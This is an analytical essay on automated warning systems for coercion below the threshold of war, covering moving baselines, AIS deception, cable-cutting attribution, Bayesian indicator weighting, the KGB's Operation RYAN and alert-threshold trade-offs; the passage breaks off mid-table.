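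Taiwan detected no Chinese military aircraft from 27 February to the morning of 6 March 2026, the longest halt since it began reporting in 2020, according to The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* (2026). Chinese naval activity continued as before. The Daily Signal counted only three days without flights in the first 70 days of each year from 2023 to 2025, or one day in 70. At that rate, a detector that treated each day as independent would put the chance of seven such days in a row at about one in eight trillion.

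That number is unrealistic because holidays and political events make quiet days cluster. It also doesn't indicate the cause. Observers proposed China's annual legislative session, the coming summit with Trump, military purges, fuel shortages and invasion. In Free Malaysia Today's *Sharp drop in Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan raises questions* (2026), the researcher Drew Thompson called the lack of a rational explanation "disconcerting". Reed and colleagues thought the legislative session and the Spring Festival had probably contributed, though a complete stop at that time of year is rare. Flights then resumed, with 36 aircraft on 17 March.

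Seasonal surges cause the opposite problem. A fleet that grows every summer will set off a detector that compares July with June. The usual fix is to compare July with previous Julys, but this requires knowing when the busy season is, and experts disagree. Taiwan's intelligence chief told Focus Taiwan (2026) that Chinese exercises peak from July to September, whereas the intelligence source in November pointed to the calmer weather later in the year. Weather also disrupts the pattern. Four of the seven days without flights in October 2026 came as Typhoon Champi approached. A rival could also time a real blockade for the season when a corrected detector expects a surge, as with the invented island's autumn exercise.

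### A moving baseline, worked through

Gradual growth is more dangerous than a surge or a lull because it may produce no alert. Suppose a system alerts when monthly warship sightings are more than 25 per cent above the average of the previous twelve months. A rival that has kept the number at 100 a month for a year could then raise it by 3 per cent every month, or about 43 per cent a year, without triggering an alert. *Less Politics, More Military* reports a similar increase near Taiwan, where the monthly number of Chinese warships rose from 142 in January 2024 to 200 in January 2025.

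| Months of growth | Sightings this month | Average of previous 12 months | Excess over average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 6 | 119 | 104 | 15% |
| 12 | 143 | 118 | 21% |
| 24 | 203 | 169 | 21% |
| 36 | 290 | 240 | 21% |

The excess levels off at 21 per cent because the average climbs as fast as the activity. After three years the rival has nearly three times as many ships near the island, but there has not been one alert, and the alert line has risen from 125 to about 300. The rival could then start a blockade with the ships already there.

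If the system always compared the count with a fixed baseline, the first year's average of 100, it would catch this and alert in the eighth month. But it would keep alerting every month after that, even if the rival had only built a bigger navy and needed somewhere to train it, and officials would soon ignore the alerts.

The choice of baseline can also make a fall in activity look like a rise. The 294 sorties in November 2026 were 30 per cent above the average for the first ten months of the year, so a system with the same 25 per cent margin but a baseline that began in January would have raised an alert. Yet November, the busiest month of 2026, was quieter than every month of 2025, when the lowest monthly total was 318. A system could reasonably show both comparisons, which together are more informative than either alone, and leave an analyst to explain the difference.

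Something like the moving baseline has already affected people. Lin and colleagues found 64 air incursions in January 2024 but at least 209 in every month from May 2024 to the end of 2025, a number that would once have been news. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense complains in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025) that China's regular patrols, three or four a month, compress its early-warning time because an attack could start from the same positions.

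### Deception

So far the rival has not tried to deceive anyone. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to prevent collisions. The crew can switch it off or transmit false information.

INDSR describes a ship near Taiwan broadcasting the name *Eternal 1* and the identity of a cargo ship that was built in 1973 and had already been scrapped. Within minutes it switched between registration numbers, and its reported draught, the depth of hull below the water, swung between 0.5 and 4.5 metres. In March 2025 tracking data showed it moored alongside a Chinese fishing vessel. A computer can easily detect this kind of false identity by checking each broadcast against a list of scrapped ships, but that check doesn't reveal what the crew was doing. INDSR suggests smuggling, unauthorised trade or espionage. Since smugglers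 have their own reasons to lie about their ships, a false identity is only weak evidence of a government plan.

A missing AIS signal is similarly ambiguous. In October 2026 a Chinese coastguard cutter twice entered restricted waters around Taiwan's Pratas Islands with its AIS transponder off. Taiwan's coastguard found it anyway, but a system that relied on AIS would have recorded no vessel there.

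A decoy, such as a barge fitted with reflectors so that it looks like a warship on radar, can cause a false alarm or draw attention away from the real fleet. Large numbers of civilian boats can have a similar effect. INDSR reports that about 2,000 Chinese fishing boats formed an inverted L some 290 miles long in the East China Sea on Christmas Day 2025, and that more than a thousand formed a rectangle in January. It interprets these formations as a sign of a high level of command and control. An analyst looking for a few dozen military vessels would have had to sort through a great many contacts.

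Satellite navigation signals can be jammed, which drowns them out, or spoofed, which replaces them with false ones. Selena Lin's hypothetical quarantine scenario begins with weeks of brief interference to satellite navigation, affecting 2 to 10 per cent of aircraft over Taiwanese cities. Each episode could be mistaken for a fault or a disturbance in the upper atmosphere. While the authorities check their equipment, China learns how much interference it takes before they notice. The scenario is not evidence that China has such a plan, but it shows why a warning system should record the loss of data as an event in its own right, without assuming that every loss is hostile.

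A rival can also plant false or misleading examples in the data from which a model learns, which is called data poisoning. This may not require a break-in, because if the baseline comes from public ship broadcasts, anyone with a transmitter can contribute to it.

The simplest method is to stay below a known trigger. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense says that when China announces drills or takes "unannounced coercive actions", the armed forces immediately set up a response centre and send units with live ammunition to tactical positions. If China hasn't announced a drill, someone in Taipei first has to decide that the activity is coercive. The Taiwanese official who described the November fleet compared it to a bank robber with a gun in his coat pocket, who frightens the teller without anyone setting off the alarm.

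Chance overlap can look like deliberate coordination. Taiwan's National Security Bureau noted that some illegal entries by Chinese citizens coincided with military drills, and suggested that Beijing might be testing coastal defences (Taipei Times, 2026). That may be so, but China held 40 combat readiness patrols in 2024, roughly one every nine days, so about a ninth of the boats would arrive on a patrol day by chance alone. The overlap is evidence of testing only if clearly more than a ninth of the boats arrive on patrol days.

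### Who cut the cable?

Even when everyone agrees on which ship caused damage, it can remain unclear whether the damage was deliberate. Since 2023, several ships have damaged cables and a gas pipeline in the Baltic Sea, usually by dragging an anchor along the seabed, and the investigations have had very different outcomes.

- **Judged accidental.** In January 2025 the Maltese-flagged *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden. Swedish prosecutors seized the ship, and about a week later ruled out sabotage. They blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.
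- **Disputed.** In October 2023 the Hong Kong-flagged *Newnew Polar Bear* broke the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. China later said this was an accident in a storm. Estonia's defence minister found it hard to believe that a captain could drag an anchor for so long without noticing.
- **Unresolved after investigation.** In November 2024 two cables broke near the path of the Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3*. Germany's defence minister assumed sabotage within a day. Five months later Sweden's accident investigators reported that they could not establish whether the crew had released the anchor deliberately or had failed to secure it.
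- **Prosecuted without a verdict on intent.** On Christmas Day 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* damaged the Estlink 2 power cable and several data cables. Finland charged the captain and two officers, who denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction.

Up to the end of 2025, no court had convicted anyone of deliberately cutting a Baltic cable. Taiwan did convict the Chinese captain of the *Hong Tai 58*, which cut a cable off the island's south-west coast in February 2025, in a prosecution that INDSR describes as the first of its kind. Taiwan has also had cable breaks with more ordinary causes. In 2026 the island of Dongyin lost its cable after bad weather apparently pushed a shipwreck onto it, according to Taipei Times.

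The *Vezhen* and the *Hong Tai 58* would have looked much alike to a warning system on the day each cable broke. Ship tracks can show that a vessel slowed down and crossed a cable just as it failed, but not whether anyone on board meant to damage it. A model trained on these cases needs a label for each one. If its builders label every unresolved break as sabotage, it will learn to treat poor seamanship as an attack, and if they label them all as accidents, it will learn to overlook a saboteur who drags an anchor. The *Yi Peng 3* case should be labeled "unknown", which leaves the model with one fewer example to learn from.

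### Is "gray zone" too elastic a label?

The same difficulty affects the whole category. RUSI traces the idea to a 2010 American defence review that referred to an "ambiguous gray area" between war and peace. It traces the term "gray zone challenges" to a 2015 paper by Philip Kapusta, in which ambiguity is a defining feature and the parties may interpret the same conflict differently. Under NATO doctrine, no defined threshold separates confrontation from armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross cautions that such language must not obscure the law. Economic measures, information operations and espionage do not by themselves trigger the law of armed conflict, and uncertainty about the facts does not excuse a failure to apply the law.

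These arguments were about policy and law, but they also apply to software. A classifier is a model that learns to sort cases into categories from examples labelled by people, so it can be no more consistent than those labels. RUSI quotes a list of gray-zone characteristics from the research organisation RAND, one of which is that an act "is not attributable". Whether an act meets this criterion depends on what investigators know, which can change. The *Hong Tai 58* case would have met it on the day of the break but not after a court convicted the captain, although the act itself had not changed.

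The gray-zone category can also be too broad to be useful. Taiwan's ruling party presented the growth in Chinese flights, which reached 5,709 in 2025, as gray-zone activity. If nearly every flight belongs in the category, the label cannot help anyone identify the dangerous ones. If analysts instead label only the flights that alarmed people at the time, the model will learn to identify alarming flights, which may not be the dangerous ones. The security analyst John Raine similarly argues that much gray-zone activity may be a feature of a difficult new peace as much as of a new kind of war.

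Governments can reasonably reply that they cannot wait for a definition of gray-zone coercion. Taiwanese defence officials told RUSI's researcher that gray-zone acts belong on an escalation ladder that could lead to a quarantine, a blockade or full military action. A government that responded only to acts that clearly met a legal test might not respond until ships were in place for a quarantine or blockade.

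The critics seem right about the label and the governments about the need. Analysts can measure cumulative pressure without deciding what to call it. Connell counts 66 Chinese government-vessel incursions near Taiwan in the first ten months of 2026, with dates, places and often hull numbers. An agency could train a model to forecast such events, or to answer a narrow question such as whether a cutter will turn back a merchant ship in the next 30 days. Two analysts would usually agree on the answer afterwards.

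But narrow questions help only if somebody thinks of them beforehand. At the end of May 2026, China's coastguard announced patrols east of Taiwan, and the next day two of its ships appeared southeast of Orchid Island. A model that forecast incursions only around Kinmen and the Pratas Islands, where all of that year's earlier incursions had taken place, would not have covered the area.

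## How many indicators become one score

In the fictional island exercise, software turned landing ships, tankers, customs delays and newspaper stories into a score of 74. These facts have no inherent numerical values, so someone has to decide how much each one counts and how to add them up. Other choices would have given a different score from the same facts.

### From records to a number

The software first converts times to one clock, discards corrupt entries and matches records that describe the same thing, so that a satellite image of a hull, a radio broadcast and a port log all attach to one ship. It counts one landing ship as three if it misses those matches, and undercounts the fleet if it merges two ships with similar names.

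It then scores each indicator, in this case from 0 for an ordinary day to 100 for what analysts would expect just before a blockade. Each indicator also has a weight, which reflects how much it should matter. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. These numbers would produce the 74:

| Indicator | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing ships load at two ports | 90 | 40% | 36 |
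| Tankers and coastguard cutters approach | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Customs officers hold up fish exports | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| State media run stories about historic rights | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Total | | 100% | 74 |

If the analysts had weighted all four indicators equally, the total would have been 65, below the threshold of 70, and the duty officer would not have been alerted. The right weights are hard to determine because the rival has never blockaded the island, so there is no past case to test them on.

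The last step produces either an index or a probability. A score of 74 is an index, not a 74 per cent chance of a blockade, although a minister could easily read it that way. To convert the index into a probability, analysts would need a record of how often blockades followed scores of about 74, and they have none.

### Four ways to combine indicators

The table is an expert-weighted index. Such an index takes little work to build, and anyone can see the weights and dispute them. But the weights are opinions, and the method doesn't require an estimate of how often landing ships load at two ports when nothing is wrong.

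Bayesian updating starts from the base rate, which is how often the hostile action occurs in the situations the system watches. It then adjusts that rate for each indicator according to how much more common the indicator is before the action than at other times. The result is a probability. When there is little history to go on, the inputs may be guesses, but each is a guess about a specific quantity.

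A trained classifier learns its weights from past cases, as Nemkova's model did with its eleven facts about recent violence. It can learn that two indicators nearly always appear together and should not count twice, if its examples include enough harmless cases in which both appeared. The scarce, inconsistent data that Balakrishnan and colleagues described may well include too few of these cases. A classifier also can't weight an indicator that nobody recorded.

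Language models can read the reports and write an assessment, with or without a probability. This lets them use information that doesn't fit in a database column, such as a paragraph in a provincial newspaper about contaminated fish. They may also detect that two reports quote the same fisherman. But there is no list of indicator weights to inspect, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its probability. A buyer could test for this by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the probability changes sensibly.

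A government can also run several methods side by side. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts compare the results of separate models trained on different types of data and at different levels of classification. They would leave a single integrated simulation for a later phase. Agreement between models is reassuring only to the extent that they use different data, because an error in a shared source, such as a ship-tracking feed, would affect every model that uses it.

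### The odds formula

Bayesian updating is easiest to follow with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio of an indicator is how many times more probable it is if the rival is preparing the hostile action than if it is not. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds come from the base rate, and each LR is the likelihood ratio of one indicator.

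Suppose the rival is preparing a blockade in 0.1 per cent of the weeks the system watches, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. In one week the system detects five indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. Together they multiply the odds by 5^5, or 3,125. The posterior odds are therefore 3,125 to 999, or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of about 76 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the indicators are conditionally independent. Among weeks when the rival is preparing a blockade, the presence of one indicator must not make the others more or less likely, and the same must hold among weeks when it is not. The indicators should still be correlated overall, because a blockade would produce all of them.

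A naval exercise violates the second half of that condition because it brings out landing ships, tankers, cutters, radio traffic and closed sea areas together. If all five indicators reflect a single exercise, the other four add no information once an analyst has seen one, so the five together count as a single likelihood ratio of 5. The posterior odds are then 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

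It may help to count weeks. Say that each indicator appears in half of the weeks when the rival is preparing a blockade and in a tenth of the others, which gives the ratio of 5. Over 100,000 weeks, the results would be:

| | Weeks with a blockade in preparation | Other weeks | Chance of a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| All five indicators appear, independently | about 3 | about 1 | 76% |
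| All five appear, always together | 50 | 9,990 | 0.5% |

An exercise that produces all five indicators takes place in one ordinary week in ten, so the indicators are not independent. If they were, they would hardly ever coincide by accident, and seeing all five together would be strong evidence of coercion. A score that treats them as independent therefore overstates the evidence.

Real cases usually fall between these extremes. If the five indicators amount to two independent pieces of evidence, the probability is 2.4 per cent; with three it is 11 per cent, and with four 38 per cent. The landing ships, tankers and cutters at the island are all part of the announced exercise, but the customs delays are not obviously part of it. The probability depends heavily on whether the delays count as separate evidence, and no formula can settle that, so somebody has to find out why the fish are being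 held up at the dock.

The opposite mistake leads to a miss. An analyst who has learned to distrust clusters may attribute five separate signs to one exercise and report 0.5 per cent when the right answer is 76 per cent. Calculating each ratio in light of what the system already knows avoids both errors. Once an exercise is under way, loaded landing ships have a ratio close to 1, but a fleet that stays past the exercise's announced end still has a high one.

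The absence of an expected indicator also counts as evidence. Suppose the rival would stockpile fuel before 80 per cent of real blockades, and does so in 20 per cent of other weeks. Stockpiles would then be absent before 20 per cent of blockades and in 80 per cent of other weeks. If analysts look and find no stockpile, the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 80, or one quarter, and the 76 per cent probability falls to 44. An index that only adds points for what it detects cannot make this correction. The correction is valid only if analysts were able to look. If cloud covers the fuel depot, the data are missing, and a system that records "no stockpile" can wrongly lower the probability and suppress a correct warning.

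### One source, many reports

Repeated reports from one source can create the same error even without an exercise. Say a fisherman sees grey ships at dusk and tells the coastguard and a local reporter. A foreign news agency picks up the story, an allied intelligence service passes it on, and an analyst mentions it in a daily summary. The database now holds five reports. If each has a likelihood ratio of 5 and the software multiplies the ratios, it will put the chance of a blockade at 76 per cent, based on one man's sighting of ships that may have been trawlers.

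Software that deletes identical texts won't catch repeated reports of the same sighting, because each organisation described it in its own words. A record of each report's original source would reveal the repetition.

AI can make the same evidence count more than once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once led Project Maven, warns that errors from a flawed model could spread through connected systems, and that generative AI output may shape wider assessments without anyone attributing it. He is writing about nuclear decisions and describes a risk rather than an incident, but the same could happen in a warning centre. If a model summarises four reports and someone files the summary, the next model to search the database could count it as a fifth report.

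### Old labels and unlinked databases

The independence problem arises even when every record is correct, and many records are wrong. A strike on an Iranian school in 2026 showed how a wrong record can go uncorrected for years. That error was in targeting, not warning, but warning software depends on similar databases of sites and their uses.

On 28 February 2026 at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a pharmacy in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

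The school building had once been part of that base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The changes were visible in public satellite images. But the code that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to US Central Command still marked the building as a military target, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026). Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have been to blame.

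The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating the record. Repeated reviews, like repeated reports, are likely to fail together if each one starts from the same label.

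Better links between the systems might not have prevented the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If this is right, people went ahead knowing the data might be stale. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but it says the failures investigators identified were the missed note and the unconnected systems.

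Stale labels in a warning system can cause both false alarms and missed threats. Trucks outside a former barracks look like mobilisation if the database doesn't show that the building is now a hospital. A commercial port that the rival's navy took over last year will attract no attention if it is still labelled "commercial". Missing links between data sources can also cause false alarms. The smaller state's food-safety agency may already have a letter about contaminated fish, but if the warning software can't search that agency's files, it will score the customs delays as pressure.

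Connecting every database is the obvious way to miss less evidence, and some targeting experts hope for that. It would have brought the 2019 note and the official record together. But each new connection is also another route by which the fisherman's story can arrive, so a government that links its databases without tracing reports to their origin may count the same report more than once.

### Operation RYAN

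The closest historical precedent for an automated warning score is RYAN, a 1980s effort by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. KGB officers around the world watched for hundreds of indicators. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the effort was also called VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise" in front.

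Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, set out the task in two secret speeches in 1981, telling his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, found the texts in Ukraine. The priority was understandable for a country that Germany had surprised in 1941, but in the passages the archive quotes, Andropov did not ask officers to avoid the opposite error, a false alarm.

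The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government partly declassified in 2015. According to the Board, Andropov created a special institute and gave it until November 1981 to prepare the first requirements, despite its pleas for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced poorly conceived requirements.

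A directive of February 1983 gave KGB stations in NATO countries twenty tasks, seven of them immediate. Officers had to find out where government leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Other instructions were to watch the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. The number of indicators eventually grew to 292. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* lists some of the stranger ones: full car parks at government buildings, officials who suddenly left dinners and balls, museums that closed to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

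The National Security Archive notes that the indicators covering missile depots, communications lines and the people who make nuclear decisions might have given real warning. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of East German files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, records a disagreement about the catalogue as a whole. Nate Jones finds it more rational than its reputation, while Benjamin Fischer finds it better suited to an earlier age, when countries needed weeks to mobilise. Fischer also thinks that some entries mirrored how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war.

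The more serious gap was the lack of a method for turning the reports into an estimate. Fischer finds no sign that the KGB or its East German partner ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators "to varying degrees", but did not make clear what they had found.

### How the requirement shaped the reports

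KGB stations had to report every two weeks even if they had no news. The requirement was sensible in principle, because headquarters needs reports from quiet weeks to judge the others. But the London station often failed to send its regular reports, and what it did send tended to be alarming. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that none of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed a surprise attack was imminent. They still forwarded whatever evidence they could find because Moscow kept asking for it.

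In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a report about a cruise-missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American air base in England. The source was a British newspaper, but the station sent the report as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also passed on a story about a local blood-donor campaign, and headquarters praised the story as especially interesting.

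Local blood drives take place in Britain whatever NATO is planning, so a report of one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Multiplying any number of these ratios still gives 1, so even a thousand reports should not have changed Moscow's estimate. Without weights, however, each report could look like additional evidence.

The collection requirement also weakened the better indicators. An alarming report is informative only if an officer is more likely to send it when there is cause for alarm. If he will send one either way because his superiors expect it, its likelihood ratio moves towards 1, however dramatic its contents. KGB field reports usually omitted specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell when a secret cable and a newspaper article were the same piece of evidence.

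The Board describes the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and the reports worried them further. The East Germans saw some of the danger. According to Schaefer and colleagues, foreign intelligence chief Markus Wolf wrote after talks in August 1984 that the services needed to keep checking whether developments really amounted to a crisis.

### The KGB's index of power

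Alongside the checklist, the KGB had a computer model that reduced the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union to one number. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from an account by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that is heavily hedged and redacted. The KGB began work on the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979.

The model drew on 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but understood that they covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

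The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70 for a comfortable margin. Below the critical level of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

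That number was an estimate of relative strength and contained no evidence that anyone in Washington was planning an attack. The KGB linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever became strong enough. The model could therefore have measured everything correctly and still given a false warning. A shrinking workforce or a run of bad budgets could push the index towards 40 without any American decision. Budgets, labour and reserves also tend to rise and fall together, like the ships in an exercise, so the 40,000 elements provided less evidence than their number suggests.

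The model's scale was also wrong. It put the Soviet Union at 45, far below the supposedly safe level, yet no attack came. The Board thinks this may have helped change minds in Moscow in autumn 1984.

### What historians dispute

The Board could not establish how far the model influenced the Politburo. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had tied the model to military plans, or that the Politburo had prepared for the index falling below 40. One sentence in the review mentions a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of that point, but its source is blacked out. The Board suspected that the leaders trusted the model, since nearly all of them had trained as engineers, but this is only a reasonable guess.

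Miles thinks historians have greatly exaggerated RYAN. Using East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, he argues that in 1983 it was still a research project on the use of computers in intelligence. That October the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been made, and the services did not settle the final list of indicators until 1986. Wolf called the project a burdensome waste of time. Miles also points out that the link between RYAN and a near-war over Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, rests mainly on one source, Oleg Gordievsky. Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, and he himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

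The National Security Archive replies with evidence that the fear was real. Soon after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister said publicly that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for attack, and a General Staff journal repeated the point in February 1984. An article from the CIA argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN's data so they could strike first, which would have made a false positive far more dangerous.

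These positions conflict less than they seem to. The archive's documents show that senior people were worried, but not that RYAN's reports were the cause. Andropov was already afraid when he launched the programme. The best examples of distorted reporting, the newspaper cable and the blood drive, date from 1984, so they cannot explain what anyone in Moscow believed in November 1983. Miles makes a strong case that no finished computer system was issuing warnings that autumn, but his account is harder to reconcile with the Board's claim that a model had been running since 1979, unless the same name covered both an older index of power and a newer attempt to process the indicators. The KGB's archives might settle this, but they have never been generally open to historians.

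Headquarters rewarded alarming reports, and officers wanted to please it. This was enough to distort the reports, whether or not the computer worked. A modern agency could recreate those conditions by judging its analysts or software on how many indicators they find.

The Board was just as critical of American intelligence agencies, which twice told the president in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Miles would largely agree with the agencies, but the Board thought they had far too little evidence to be so sure and had explained away facts that did not fit. It wanted analysts to set out a few competing explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm from wrongly rejecting it. In the island's case, ministers would then hear that a routine exercise is by far the most likely explanation, and also how much harm would result if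 they assumed that and the island was blockaded instead.

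## Where the alert threshold is set

In the island exercise, a score of 74 alerts the duty officer and a score of 55 does not, because the threshold is set at 70. A threshold of 50 would have caught the blockade that the rival disguised as its usual autumn exercise, but it would also have alerted the duty officer to many real exercises. The right threshold depends on how well the score separates preparations for a blockade from everything else, how rare blockades are, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The question of harm is more for ministers than for engineers.

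### Detection and false alarms

In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, a 2024 paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, Azar Gat retells a story that Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, used to explain the difficulty of judging warnings. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace. After thousands of days, the blue parrot has always been right and the red parrot always wrong. Zeira asked which one you would believe.

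If war comes on one day in a thousand, a system that never sounds an alert is 99.9 per cent accurate and useless. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a warning system, and a buyer needs two other figures. The detection rate is the share of real cases in which the alert sounds. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases in which it sounds. Both rates are zero for a system that never sounds an alert and 100 per cent for one that always does, so neither system provides any information.

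Real software falls somewhere between the two parrots. The study of cyber incidents plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a curve that starts with the blue parrot and ends with the red one. Statisticians call this curve the receiver operating characteristic, a name that comes from wartime radar. The closer the curve comes to high detection with few false alarms, the better the system.

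Lowering the threshold from 70 to 65 will catch more blockades but cause more false alarms, and raising it to 75 will do the reverse. To reduce missed blockades and false alarms at the same time, a government needs better evidence or better analysis of the evidence it has.

### Three objects over North America

In February 2023 the United States changed a radar filter, with publicly visible results. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had drifted across the country. Two days later General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, admitted that his command had failed to detect earlier balloons of the same kind.

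Radars pick up birds, weather and other slow-moving clutter, so operators filter out anything below a chosen speed, using what VanHerck called "velocity gates". A balloon drifting with the wind may easily be slow enough for the gates to remove it. After the Chinese balloon, the command adjusted the gates to pick up smaller, slower objects. Fighters then shot down three objects in three days: one off northern Alaska on 10 February, one over the Yukon on the 11th and one over Lake Huron on the 12th.

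On 16 February President Biden said intelligence agencies thought all three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions. He also said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky. The earlier misses and the later false alarms came from largely the same radars at different settings.

The filters probably don't fully explain the detections, because people were also watching the sky more closely after the first balloon. The three objects were real, and officials thought the one off Alaska, at about 40,000 feet, might endanger airliners. But all three were apparently false alarms about foreign surveillance.

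A second threshold separated detecting an object from firing at it. The pilots used missiles that cost roughly $400,000 each, and one missed. Biden's critics had just attacked him for waiting too long to shoot down the Chinese balloon, so another delay would have looked politically damaging. The command could have kept its more sensitive filters and still shot at fewer objects.

### How many alerts are true

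Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate answers the duty officer's question, which is how likely this particular alert is to be true. That depends on the base rate as well. Suppose the island's software takes one reading a day for 1,000 days, a little under three years, and the rival is preparing a blockade on just one of them. (Real preparations would last longer than a day, but one day keeps the sums simple.)

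| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected true alerts | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Expected false alerts | about 20 | about 1 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 4.5% | about 38% |
| Chance of missing the blockade | 5% | 40% |

A supplier could honestly advertise the loose setting as having 95 per cent detection and only 2 per cent false positives, even though an alert would have only about a 4.5 per cent chance of being right. Of every 1,000 days, 999 are ordinary, and 2 per cent of those produce about 20 false alerts, compared with roughly one true alert. The odds formula gives the same result, because the likelihood ratio of 47.5 (95 divided by 2) multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 1 to 21. A minister who heard only the advertised figures might mistake the 95 per cent detection rate for the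 chance that an alert is right.

With the strict setting, alerts are much more likely to be true, and more than a third of them are. But the chance of missing the blockade is eight times as high.

The base rate can also change while the software stays the same. If the rival were preparing a blockade on ten of the 1,000 days, about 32 per cent of the alerts at the loose setting would be true. The same alert therefore deserves more attention in a tense period than in a quiet one, but an officer who has learned over quiet years that alerts are nearly always false may keep assuming so when tensions rise.

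Governments also rarely have just one alarm. Suppose the island's government runs 50, covering different ports, cables and stretches of sea, and each gives a false alert on 1 per cent of days. If the alarms are independent, the chance of no false alerts on an ordinary day is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one is about 39 per cent a day, and the chance of a whole week without any is about 3 per cent. To reduce the daily chance to 1 per cent, each alarm could give a false alert on only about one day in 5,000. Alarms that share a source would tend to go off together, so there would be fewer days with false alerts, but the false alerts on those days would be more convincing.

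### The cost rule

Whether 20 false alerts are too many depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is preparing a blockade, *F* the cost of an alert when it is not, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning no alert when it is. Raising the alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not raising it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The government should raise the alert when the first is smaller:

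(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed blockade and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for an alert is a 50 per cent probability of a blockade. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 divided by 101, or about 1 per cent. An alert that only just passes that threshold will be false about 99 times in 100. When blockades are rare, a government with these priorities should expect most alerts to be false.

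The threshold rises if false alarms do more harm, and a visible response can make them much more harmful. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm when ministers only meet, and being caught unprepared by a blockade does 100. If the alert also sends warships to sea, with a 9 per cent chance of provoking a clash that does another 100 units of harm, the average harm from a false alarm is 1 plus 9, or 10. A miss is then only ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of a clash would double the harm from a false alarm and push the threshold to about 2 per cent.

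The rule can also be used to choose between the loose and strict settings. This table gives the average total loss over the 1,000 days, in multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

| | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 10 |
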